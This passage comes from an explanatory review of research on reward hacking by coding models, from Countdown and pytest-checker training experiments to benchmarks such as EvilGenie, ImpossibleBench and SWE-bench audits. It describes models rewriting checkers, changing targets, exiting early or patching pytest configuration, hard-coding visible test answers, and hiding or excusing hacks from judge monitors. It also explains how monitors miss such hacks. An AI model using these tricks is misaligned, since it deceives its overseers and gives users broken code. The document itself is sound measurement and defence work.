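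The model earns the proxy reward if the checking function it returns accepts its answer, so it can earn that reward by rewriting the check or changing the problem. The researchers separately evaluate the expression against the original numbers and target to get the true reward, which they don't use in training. An answer that earns the proxy reward but not the true one counts as a hack.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, directly on the proxy. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the game, even though the loophole was available throughout.

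The results changed when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model. They kept only the 15,599 examples that passed the check. This is common practice, but a filter based on the proxy can't remove examples that hack the proxy. About 1.2 percent of the remaining examples, fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had produced unprompted.

After this fine-tuning, models still hacked at a rate close to zero. Once reinforcement learning began, the hacking rates of susceptible models rose sharply within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked when trained without the examples, ended at 96.3 percent. Qwen3-8B also passed 96 percent in the final evaluation, though it started more slowly. In both models the true reward fell as hacking rose, so they gave up a skill they already had. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and some smaller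 models stayed below 20 percent.

The examples also affected which hack the model used. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked, it almost always replaced the checking function with one that accepts anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained without the examples, reached a hacking rate of 60.7 percent and always changed the target instead. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it failed to find a solution, calculated that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 is 175, and changed the target to 175.

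To confirm that the hacked examples were responsible, the researchers removed them and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true success rate settled at about 78 percent, the highest of any condition they tried.

They also varied the share of hacked examples in fine-tuning sets of 2,000. Llama 3.2 3B had stayed below 20 percent after the original fine-tuning, but it reached about 80 percent when 5 percent of the examples were hacks. Those 100 hacked examples were fewer than the original set contained, so their share seems to matter more than their number. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, by contrast, levelled off at about 19 percent with 5 percent contamination, far below the 60 percent it reached with no examples at all. The 1,900 honest examples may have lowered its rate more than the 100 hacked ones raised it, although the researchers did not test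 this.

The cheating partly carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models tasks from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, with up to three visible tests each. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a separate language model confirmed as cheating rose from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The trained models mostly wrote the visible answers into their code, a different trick from the one they had learned in Countdown. On harder problems from LeetCode, an interview-practice site, the highest rate was 14 percent.

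### The same tests under a leaky and a strict checker

Countdown has an exact true reward, but it is a small game and therefore somewhat unrealistic. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) instead uses competitive programming, with two checkers labeled leaky and strict. The leaky checker runs a submission with pytest, a standard tool for testing Python code. The strict checker calls the submitted function directly, in a separate process, and compares its output with the expected text. Only the leaky checker affects the reward.

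The researchers focused on three ways to get incorrect code past pytest. A submission can end the process with a success code before pytest checks anything. It can return an object that evaluates as equal to anything pytest compares it with. It can also include a configuration file that pytest loads automatically and that changes failed tests into passes. None of these works on the strict checker.

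Hu and colleagues trained four open models (Qwen2.5-Coder at 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B) for 500 steps of GRPO on 1,461 difficult problems and held back another 163 for evaluation. An answer earned 4 points if it passed the leaky checker and contained a complete reasoning section. Good formatting earned up to 1 more.

In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the three tricks. With all four models, the leaky pass rate rose during training while the strict pass rate stayed near zero, so almost all the passing submissions were hacks. The researchers also varied the rest of the prompt, from asking the model to hack to saying that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. Prompts that prohibited hacking delayed it and modestly reduced it but did not stop it.

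The second version tested whether models would hack without such a prompt. The researchers generated about 49,000 documents that describe the tricks as misaligned behaviour, then trained the models further on them as ordinary text. After normal instruction training, the models began reinforcement learning with a prompt that did not mention hacking. The leaky pass rate again rose above the strict rate in all four models. Llama and Gemma mostly ended the process early, while the larger Qwen model mostly used the configuration file.

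Two controls show that the tricks came from combining the documents with reinforcement learning. Models given only one of the two rarely passed even the leaky checker. The problems were so hard that honest attempts seldom earned any reward, and *Kevin* attributes the hacking in its smaller model to the same situation. Because there was almost no honest success to lose, these runs couldn't show a true score rising and then falling.

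The withheld checker detected hacks that the models often left out of their explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the reasoning with the code in submissions that contained a confirmed hack. After training on the documents, the two Qwen models hid the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30 percent of their hacked submissions. Llama and Gemma did so in close to 100 percent of theirs, although nothing in the reward encouraged concealment.

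The strict checker runs the same tests as the leaky one, so a submission that stores the expected answers passes both. Hu and colleagues found that stored answers explain most of the strict passes by the Qwen models after training on the documents. The lookup-table compiler would also have passed a checker of this kind. Both new tests and a separate checker are needed, because new tests can catch stored answers and a separate checker can catch tampering with pytest.

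Repeated feedback from the leaky checker can also lead models to hack without further training. Hu and colleagues took other models, which they had not trained, and showed them ten submissions from the hacking Qwen model, all of which had passed the leaky checker on other problems. GPT-5.5 hacked in 0.4 percent of its first attempts. When a first attempt failed, the researchers returned the error messages and let the model try again for up to eight rounds, and GPT-5.5 hacked in 24.9 percent of those cases. The two percentages have different denominators, because the second covers only problems where the first attempt failed. Still, a check on first attempts alone would have found almost no hacking by GPT-5.5, and coding agents can normally try again after a failure.

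### Training on weak tests without a trick to learn

In all of these training experiments, a single trick works on nearly every task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a more ordinary weakness: too few tests to catch every wrong program. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred more. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems for 400 steps of GRPO, rewarding one group of models by the original tests and another by the extra ones. Zhang specified the main analysis in advance and repeated each run with five random seeds.

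The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems, as measured by the extra tests, than the models trained on the stronger tests. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Results were similar for two other small models.

The weak tests did accept some bad code. Zhang audited the 2,821 submissions that passed the weak tests and failed the strong ones, and found that about 48 percent were genuinely wrong. But the untrained models had already produced the same wrong outputs, and the share of rewarded answers made up of these outputs did not grow during training, even when training was continued to twice as many steps.

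A likely reason for the difference is that these wrong programs had little in common. A program that mishandles an empty list earns reward only on problems whose tests omit empty lists. Rewriting the checker or ending the process early works on every problem, so each success reinforces the same behaviour. Zhang's models were also small and his runs short, and he makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

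He could also predict where the weak tests would reward wrong code. Before training, he drew 16 solutions to each problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. The problems flagged by this count were largely the ones where wrong answers later earned reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

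## Whether a gap between visible and hidden tests means gaming

A hidden test suite flags any program that passes every visible test but fails at least one hidden test. Such a gap does not prove gaming, because in Zhang's audit about half of the programs that passed his weak tests and failed the strong ones were not actually wrong. To measure the suite's false alarms and misses, researchers need another way to decide which programs are gamed.

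### A detector checked by hand

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) used human review to address this question. The researchers gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. The agents were OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5), Anthropic's Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each problem, the researchers withheld a random 30 percent of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. Each agent had ten minutes and full access to a folder containing the problem, the remaining tests and the script that ran them, so it could tamper with the tests.

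The researchers checked each submission with the hidden tests, a search for edits to the test files, and several language model judges. The judges read the problem and the final code, and classified the code as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A person then reviewed everything that any of these checks had flagged as a possible hack, 27 problems in all.

Gabor and colleagues count hard-coded answers and tampering with the tests as reward hacking, but put heuristic solutions in a separate category of misaligned behaviour. A heuristic solution uses a real method that works for many of the tests but doesn't solve the general problem. For example, one program worked out the answer by brute force for small inputs and returned 0 for all large ones.

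They also separated out nine ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. In one, any pair of numbers with a certain property is correct, but the tests accept only one particular pair, so a program that doesn't hard-code that pair has almost no chance of passing. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. On the other 145 problems, Codex did so on one, Claude Code on three and Gemini on none.

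Claude Code gives the most informative test of the hidden suite because it wrote by far the most heuristic solutions. Converting the published percentages for the 145 unambiguous problems back into counts gives:

| Claude Code's solution | Passed all tests | Passed visible, failed hidden | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Hard-coded answers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
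| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 24 |

(The text of the paper says that three hard-coded solutions failed the visible tests, but its table has two.)

The visible tests rejected 26 of the 33 hacks and heuristics, so a developer would not have accepted those programs. Of the seven that passed, the hidden tests caught four and missed three. The hidden tests also flagged two honest programs, so a third of their six flags were false alarms.

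Across all three agents, the hidden tests flagged nine submissions to unambiguous problems, and four of the nine were honest. Those four were the only false alarms among about 260 honest programs that passed the visible tests. Three were too slow and one overlooked an unusual case. Each failed only one hidden test, so a rule that required two failures would have cleared them all. Gabor and colleagues kept the one-failure rule because agents often combine a general method with some hard-coding, and such programs can pass many of the hidden tests.

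The three misses were heuristics that exploited a poor spread of test cases. The hidden tests were a random sample from the same suite as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps in coverage. A program that gives wrong answers on 5 percent of the inputs in such a suite will pass ten hidden tests about 60 percent of the time, while a program that only stores the visible answers will almost certainly fail them. Tests chosen this way therefore catch memorized answers but often miss a method that is nearly right, whether or not the agent wrote it in good faith.

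The count of 33 also depends partly on a judge model. The human reviewers looked at heuristics that passed all the tests, but the paper doesn't list heuristics that failed the visible tests among the cases they reviewed, so most of those 24 probably have only GPT-5's label.

The search for edited files found that, on the unambiguous problems, Gemini altered the test script once and deleted the test files five times after its program had passed. Gabor and colleagues count the alteration as a hack, since it removed a time limit, and the deletions as misaligned behaviour, probably a habit left over from training Gemini to clean up its own files. Hidden tests couldn't have caught any of this because the program was correct in all six cases.

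### How well the judges did on a handful of cases

Gabor and colleagues found that the judges were highly effective and that adding hidden tests improved detection only minimally. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, and GPT-5 had one false alarm and no misses. When the researchers later tested ten models in a common agent program, they used GPT-5 as the only judge and dropped the hidden tests.

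That conclusion rests on very few cases. The paper reports 12 true cases of reward hacking among 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. However, its counts of flags and errors for each judge add up only if there were 11, and its other tables put four of those on unambiguous problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed all four. The better judges caught all four, but a judge that misses half of all hacks would also catch all four one time in sixteen. Apart from some spot checks, the human reviewers relied on the automatic checks to find suspicious submissions, so a hack that every automatic check missed would probably not have been counted as a miss.

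On the ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed two cases of gaming, both on a problem with an incorrect test. The agents had written special code to pass that test, but GPT-5 saw only the problem and the solution, so the code could have looked like an ordinary mistake. Two of its false alarms were programs that computed the right answer and then matched the exact number of decimal places the tests required.

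When gaming is rare, a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs by GPT-5 on longer tasks, or 2.3 percent. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR's judge had a false-alarm rate of 4.6 percent and missed 16.7 percent of hacks. At those rates, 1,000 runs would include about 23 hacks. The judge would catch about 19 of them and flag about 45 honest runs. Fewer than a third of its flags would be correct.

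### The case for treating any gap as gaming

Zhao and colleagues define reward hacking as the gap between visible and hidden tests. They argue that because SpecBench's hidden tests add no new requirements, a compliant program should pass both suites, so any gap shows that the agent optimized the visible score beyond its real compliance.

If the hidden tests are fair, this argument shows that a program with a gap doesn't meet the specification, but the visible tests may not have caused the failure. An agent that tries to meet the whole specification but isn't capable enough will also leave a gap, because the visible tests are easier to pass. Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of failure in their own experiments.

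In one experiment, the agent received more informative visible tests while the hidden suite stayed the same. One version added tests that combine features, and another added combination tests about as difficult as the hidden ones. If the gap came from what the visible tests rewarded, it should shrink once those tests also rewarded combining features.

For the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. With 11 hidden tests, that is roughly four failed tests reduced to one. The agent could evidently build most of what the specification asked for, but had not done so when the visible tests didn't reward it. This is good evidence that the original gap came from optimizing a weak proxy.

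On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues think the agent struggled because the added tests made conflicting demands on closely connected code. Gaps on this task ranged from 0 to 99 points across runs using the AIDE search method, so some of the increase may be due to chance. On several other tasks the gap hardly changed, which suggests the combinations were simply hard to build. The gap therefore reflects poor incentives on one task and mostly limited ability on another, and only adding visible tests distinguished the two.

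Zhao and colleagues also inspected representative programs by hand and sorted the generated systems into genuine solutions, feature isolation (features work separately but not together), edge-case gaps and deliberate exploits. Feature isolation and edge-case gaps were much more common than deliberate exploits. Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more feature isolation, as one would expect if much of the gap between visible and hidden tests reflects ability.

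### A compiler that never saw the visible tests

An appendix to the same paper has the strongest evidence that the gap does not necessarily mean gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program, under continuous human supervision. Its developers tested it against the GCC torture suite, a standard collection of more than 900 C programs, and never against SpecBench. It still had a gap of 14.5 points on SpecBench's compiler tests, passing 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones.

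Nearly all of the gap came from tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. Claude's C Compiler accepted many invalid programs, including one that calls a function with too many arguments. Nobody had noticed the fault because the torture suite only checks that valid programs run correctly.

Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking because the compiler was optimized for an incomplete test suite. The suite's structure does explain the fault, but this gap can't measure gaming of SpecBench's visible tests, because the model never developed the compiler against them. A human team that relied on the same suite could easily have made the same omission.

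The measured gap is probably also too small. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 come from the torture suite, which the compiler had already passed in full, so those tests were not hidden for this compiler. Counting only the other 149, it passed about 99, or 66 percent, which would put the gap at around 31 points.

SpecBench's gap is best understood as how much the visible score overstates compliance with the specification. That helps someone deciding whether to rely on the software, since a database that can't combine its features is broken whatever the reason. EvilGenie's hidden tests are the same kind as its visible ones, so a gap there is rarer and points more directly to memorized answers, though four of the nine flags were still false alarms. Neither gap shows why a particular program failed.

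### Confirming a suspected hack

Khalifa and colleagues had no exact check for cheating on ordinary programming problems. Because a bug can also make a program pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, they count such a program as a hack only if a language model, GPT-5-nano, confirms it after reading the code and both sets of tests. GPT-5-nano checks for values copied from the visible tests and for constant answers that could never work in general.

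Khalifa and colleagues give examples of both a bug and gaming. The bug is in a solution to a problem about rearranging a list, which uses a sensible general method but omits the step that resets the smallest element to 1. It passes all three visible tests, which happen to contain a 1, but is likely to fail on other lists. The gaming example is a function that should find a number's largest divisor but always returns 1, with a comment that the implementation has been overridden to make the test pass.

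To check the judge, the researchers compared its labels with those of human annotators for eight versions of the models on two sets of problems. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. That is reasonable agreement, but the judge's errors could still produce a small change in a low hacking rate.

Their hacking rate covers only solutions that pass the visible tests, because a solution that fails them has neither solved the task nor successfully exploited the reward. Including failures would also give a model that passes nothing a hacking rate of zero. Gabor and colleagues count hacking attempts whether or not they succeed. With heuristics included, Claude Code's rate in EvilGenie is 33 of 145 (23 percent) if failed attempts are counted and 7 of 70 (10 percent) if they aren't.

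In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled each run separately for whether it contained a shortcut and whether the shortcut succeeded. They collected 173,561 runs in which the open model Qwen3-8B had up to three attempts at a contest problem. A GPT-5.4 judge decided whether the final files contained a shortcut, and a second judge model agreed in 95.9 percent of the runs it checked. The researchers counted a shortcut as successful if the program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. In 150 runs where the model couldn't edit the tests, the program contained a shortcut but still passed the hidden tests, so checking only for a gap would have missed these shortcuts.

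A detector's performance depends heavily on how its training data is labeled. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize either successful exploits or all attempts, then compared runs on the same problem. Where the model could edit the tests, classifiers trained on successful exploits ranked a run with a shortcut above an honest one only 13 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Classifiers trained on all attempts ranked the run with the shortcut higher 96 to nearly 100 percent of the time. The labels for successful exploits had put failed shortcuts in the same class as honest work, so a developer who uses the visible-hidden gap to label training data for a monitor would be training it to ignore shortcuts that didn't work.

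### Tests that an honest program cannot pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids having to interpret a gap by using tests that a program can pass only by violating the specification. The tests come from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed them to contradict the task description. In the one-off version, a single test expects a wrong answer. In the conflicting version, two tests expect different answers for the same input. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to edit them and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. The pass rate is therefore the cheating rate, and an ideal agent scores 0 percent.

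GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 percent. GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (3 of 103).

Cheating rates on ImpossibleBench depend heavily on the instructions, so a score describes a model under a particular set of instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loose prompt and 1 percent with the strictest one. The choice of prompt made no significant difference on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents a way to hand an impossible task back to a person cut GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

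A pass is also slightly weaker proof of gaming than it seems. To check the altered SWE-bench tests, Zhong and colleagues ran them on the original fix and on a submission that changed nothing. Both should fail an impossible test, but one of them passed in 8.8 percent of the one-off alterations, which the researchers removed. They couldn't run this check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions, so a few faulty alterations could account for GPT-5's three passes there.

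When Gabor and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, passes fell almost to zero. Most of the remaining passing solutions seemed general enough to accommodate the unexpected tests. They add that many of the cases counted as cheating involve an agent correcting a test that is wrong, which breaks an explicit instruction but which some users would welcome.

ImpossibleBench also gives no information about failed attempts, or about what a model does when it could solve the task honestly. It can measure a model's tendency to cheat, but it can't check a particular piece of software, because a developer can't make real work impossible.

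### Judges tested on known cheating

Nearly every pass on ImpossibleBench is a violation, so it gives a much larger test of judge models than EvilGenie's handful of cases. Zhong and colleagues collected 2,371 passing runs from the impossible SWE-bench tasks and 193 from the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, then asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to identify the cheating.

On LiveCodeBench the judges caught 86 to 89 percent. On SWE-bench, where a change can involve several files in a large project, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent. In some of the misses, the agent gave a plausible excuse. One task was to make a database tool prefer a new setting over an outdated one, but the altered test expected the opposite. The agent satisfied the test and described the result as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted this explanation.

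These results are consistent with EvilGenie's, since its problems are also short contest tasks and Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in larger projects. The judges in both studies are now old, and newer ones may do better. But code is hardest to judge in large projects, where developers most need help because nobody has time to read all the code.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in three solvable machine-learning tasks but still relies on judges to decide whether the agent took them. The judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, see each run's scores on both public and held-out data. The average hacking rates range from about 21 percent for a Kimi model to 76 percent for a Claude Opus model, and include any errors the two judges share.

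### Planted traps

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) modifies Terminal Bench, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. It adds a folder containing each task's reference solution and the tests that would grade it, to imitate an accidental leak. Monitoring software records any access to these files, so no judge has to interpret the agent's code or explanations.

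The researchers ran five agents on every task with five levels of warning. Three of the levels are shown here, with the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files:

| Model | No warning | General warning not to exploit vulnerabilities | Explicit ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
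| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, since a developer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't name a vulnerability that nobody has found. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose, but each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs, so a difference of 12 points could be due to chance.

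With the general warning, half of the recorded hacks began in the first quarter of the run, so opening the files was not a last resort for many agents. Agents also opened them more often on harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on ImpossibleBench, where models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. They suggest that even cheating on a difficult codebase requires understanding it.

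Roth and colleagues describe their method as sound but not complete. Every flag reflects a real access to the files, but the method misses agents that game a task in any other way, so the rates are a lower bound. For example, it would not have caught the lookup-table compiler from SpecBench, which needed only the visible tests and a compiler already on the machine.

The soundness claim also covers only whether an agent accessed the tests, not what it intended. The researchers describe the note in the planted folder as telling agents not to explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. Without a warning in the prompt, an agent that opened the files may not have broken any instruction. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. An explicit ban in the prompt makes the evidence of a violation much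 stronger, though in one run with the ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it could run the forbidden files because the ban mentioned only reading them.

The researchers also ran four of the models on the two earlier benchmarks. The models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of ImpossibleBench's tasks and on at most 2 percent of EvilGenie's. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A low cheating rate on one of these benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that a model would behave well on another.

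## Whether passing hidden tests means the software works

The coding experiments described so far use the hidden pass rate as the true result. But people write hidden tests too, so a hidden suite can pass a program that doesn't do what the user asked for or fail one that does.

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that the project's developers later resolved. The agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Some of the grading tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fix. Others check that existing features still work. The agent doesn't see the tests, so the whole suite acts as a withheld signal.

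### Wrong programs that pass

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured this problem before coding agents were common. Their paper, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, described a DeepMind system that wrote programs for programming contests. In existing datasets of contest problems, they found that 30 to 60 percent of the programs that passed every test were incorrect. They generated additional tests for their own dataset, CodeContests, and reduced the rate to 4 percent.

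Contest problems specify their inputs and outputs exactly, so it is fairly easy to write more tests for them. Issues in large projects are often vaguer, and estimates of how often agents pass SWE-bench Verified tasks without resolving the issue depend on how hard researchers look. The lowest estimate comes from UTBoost, which added tests to the benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that UTBoost showed this had happened on 5.3 percent of the tasks.

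*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 patches from three coding systems, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only some of each project's tests, and 68 of the patches failed when the researchers ran all the tests. The researchers then generated inputs on which a patch and the official fix might behave differently, and found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) review these results in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*.

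A difference in behaviour is not necessarily an error, because the issue may not specify the behaviour. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. If those proportions hold for all 260, between 8.5 and 28 percent of the 877 patches are wrong, depending on how many of the uncertain ones are wrong. About a third of the patches judged wrong were wrong because they made additional changes to the program's behaviour.

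In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher rate. They generated plausible but wrong patches to find what the existing tests missed, then wrote tests to fill the gaps. The stronger suites rejected 19.78 percent of the previously passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80 to 62.20 percent, which moved it to fifth place.

Some of those rejections may be undeserved. Wu and colleagues point out that Yu's team found 53 tasks, before the main evaluation, whose new tests depended on incidental details of the official fix. The team revised or removed those tests. It also classified by hand a sample of 100 of the 2,184 rejected patches.

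### Writing wrong patches on purpose

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches that were meant to be wrong but still pass each project's own tests, then ran those tests on them. A task counted as hackable if at least one such patch passed.

On SWE-bench Verified, the first round of attempts succeeded on 9 of 49 tasks. After Claude received the logs of its failures, two more rounds raised the total to 14, or 29 percent. An agent working on the benchmark normally gets no such logs, so the first result is more representative.

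Rajan also tested R2E-Gym, a collection of 4,578 tasks for training coding agents. Accepting a wrong patch there means rewarding it. Claude had one attempt at each of 20 tasks from six projects. Of the 16 tasks that gave a usable result, 4 accepted the wrong patch. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be about 10 to 50 percent.

The 49 tasks behind these rates also came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Running the tests confirmed that the patches passed, but the rates depend on the assumption that patches written to be wrong really were wrong. They show only that someone can write wrong patches that pass the tests, not how often agents do so when they are trying to fix the issue.

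Rajan compared the scores of 134 public submissions to the benchmark. On average, their pass rate was 14.1 percentage points higher on the hackable tasks than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. This fits the idea that agents benefit from weak tests, but the hackable tasks may be easier in ways the ratings missed. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the difference from 25.6 points, and a finer rating might reduce it further. All 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so the narrow confidence interval (11.8 to 16.5 points) doesn't account for chance in which tasks were sampled.

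Rajan then asked a language model to write new tests that would block the wrong patches on 11 tasks. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the official fix. One could pass only if a function that converts special characters into HTML codes did the opposite. A second language model, used as a judge, had read some of these faulty tests and approved them. Rajan added a step that first ran every new test on the official fix and requested replacements for those that failed. The judge rated 9 of the 11 tasks as repaired after this change.

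That step removes broken tests, but it can't remove a test that only the official fix is likely to pass. Wu and colleagues note that adding tests for a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number that pass. Each added test therefore lowers the risk of accepting wrong code and raises the risk of rejecting correct code.

### Correct programs that fail

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 partly to remove unfair tests. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and 500 became the new benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a later audit that found many unfair tests remained.

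The auditors didn't choose tasks at random. They took the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem that they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4 percent of the 138, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One issue asked a tool that draws diagrams of Python code to show type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct patch with a different name fails immediately.
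- In 26 tasks, the tests checked features that the description left out. One official fix had resolved three issues in a mathematical function, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only the last.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4 percent figure covers only the tasks the auditors examined, which were ones o3 often failed. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 percent of all 500. Any faults among the other 362 would raise that share, but o3 passed those tasks consistently, so their tests are more likely to be too weak than too strict.

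An agent that solved every sound task and failed all 82 faulty ones would score 83.6 percent. The best score when OpenAI published the audit was 80.9 percent, so there was little room left for honest improvement to raise scores. Higher scores increasingly required a model to pass unfair tests, either by guessing luckily or because it had seen the official fix in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. In July 2026 it reported an audit of that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents that could run the code then reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one.

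| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Reason for reviewing a task | o3 did not solve it consistently | Automated filter flagged it |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% and 34.1% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro tasks are faulty, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks as closely as the flagged ones, so the estimate leaves out any faults that the filter missed.

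Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions omitted or misstated requirements. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. This last fault was the one the engineers chose most often for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents.

A model can still pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3 percent of SWE-bench Pro. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound one. Broken tasks therefore affect the score both by failing models that deserve to pass and by passing models that may not.

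OpenAI conducted both audits. It sells models that are scored on these benchmarks, and unfair tests are a convenient explanation for its models' failures. But it had created one of the benchmarks it criticized and recommended the other, and it published examples that outsiders can check.

A small independent check seems to conflict with the audits, but it measured something different. METR, a non-profit evaluator, showed project maintainers 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one of the issues. OpenAI had asked whether the tests would reject some correct patch, while METR asked whether a particular failed patch was good enough to accept. A task with an unfair test can still receive a patch that deserves to fail. METR's 31 patches also weren't a random sample.

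### Requirements that nobody tested

A suite can test every program fairly and still leave out part of the specification. The clearest case is Claude's C Compiler, whose gap on SpecBench came mostly from accepting invalid programs, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop and one that stores text in a numeric variable.

Zhao and colleagues' breakdown of the 299 hidden tests shows how much the score depends on the kinds of test in the suite. Of these tests, 150 come from the GCC torture suite, 88 combine several language features, and 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid code. The compiler failed about 50 tests in all but passed more than 97 percent of the feature combinations, so it must have failed nearly 50 of the 61 rejection tests.

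Without those 61 tests, it would have passed about 99 percent of the hidden suite, and the gap between its visible and hidden scores would have disappeared. Adding more valid programs to the torture suite would not have exposed the fault.

SpecBench's hidden suite has the same weakness, since its writers could test only the requirements they thought of. Zhao and colleagues caution that a small gap doesn't prove a program is correct in every possible use.

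### Asking the people who would have to accept the code

Maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to merge a proposed change into the project. Their decision is the closest available thing to ground truth for this kind of work, and METR has compared it with test results twice.

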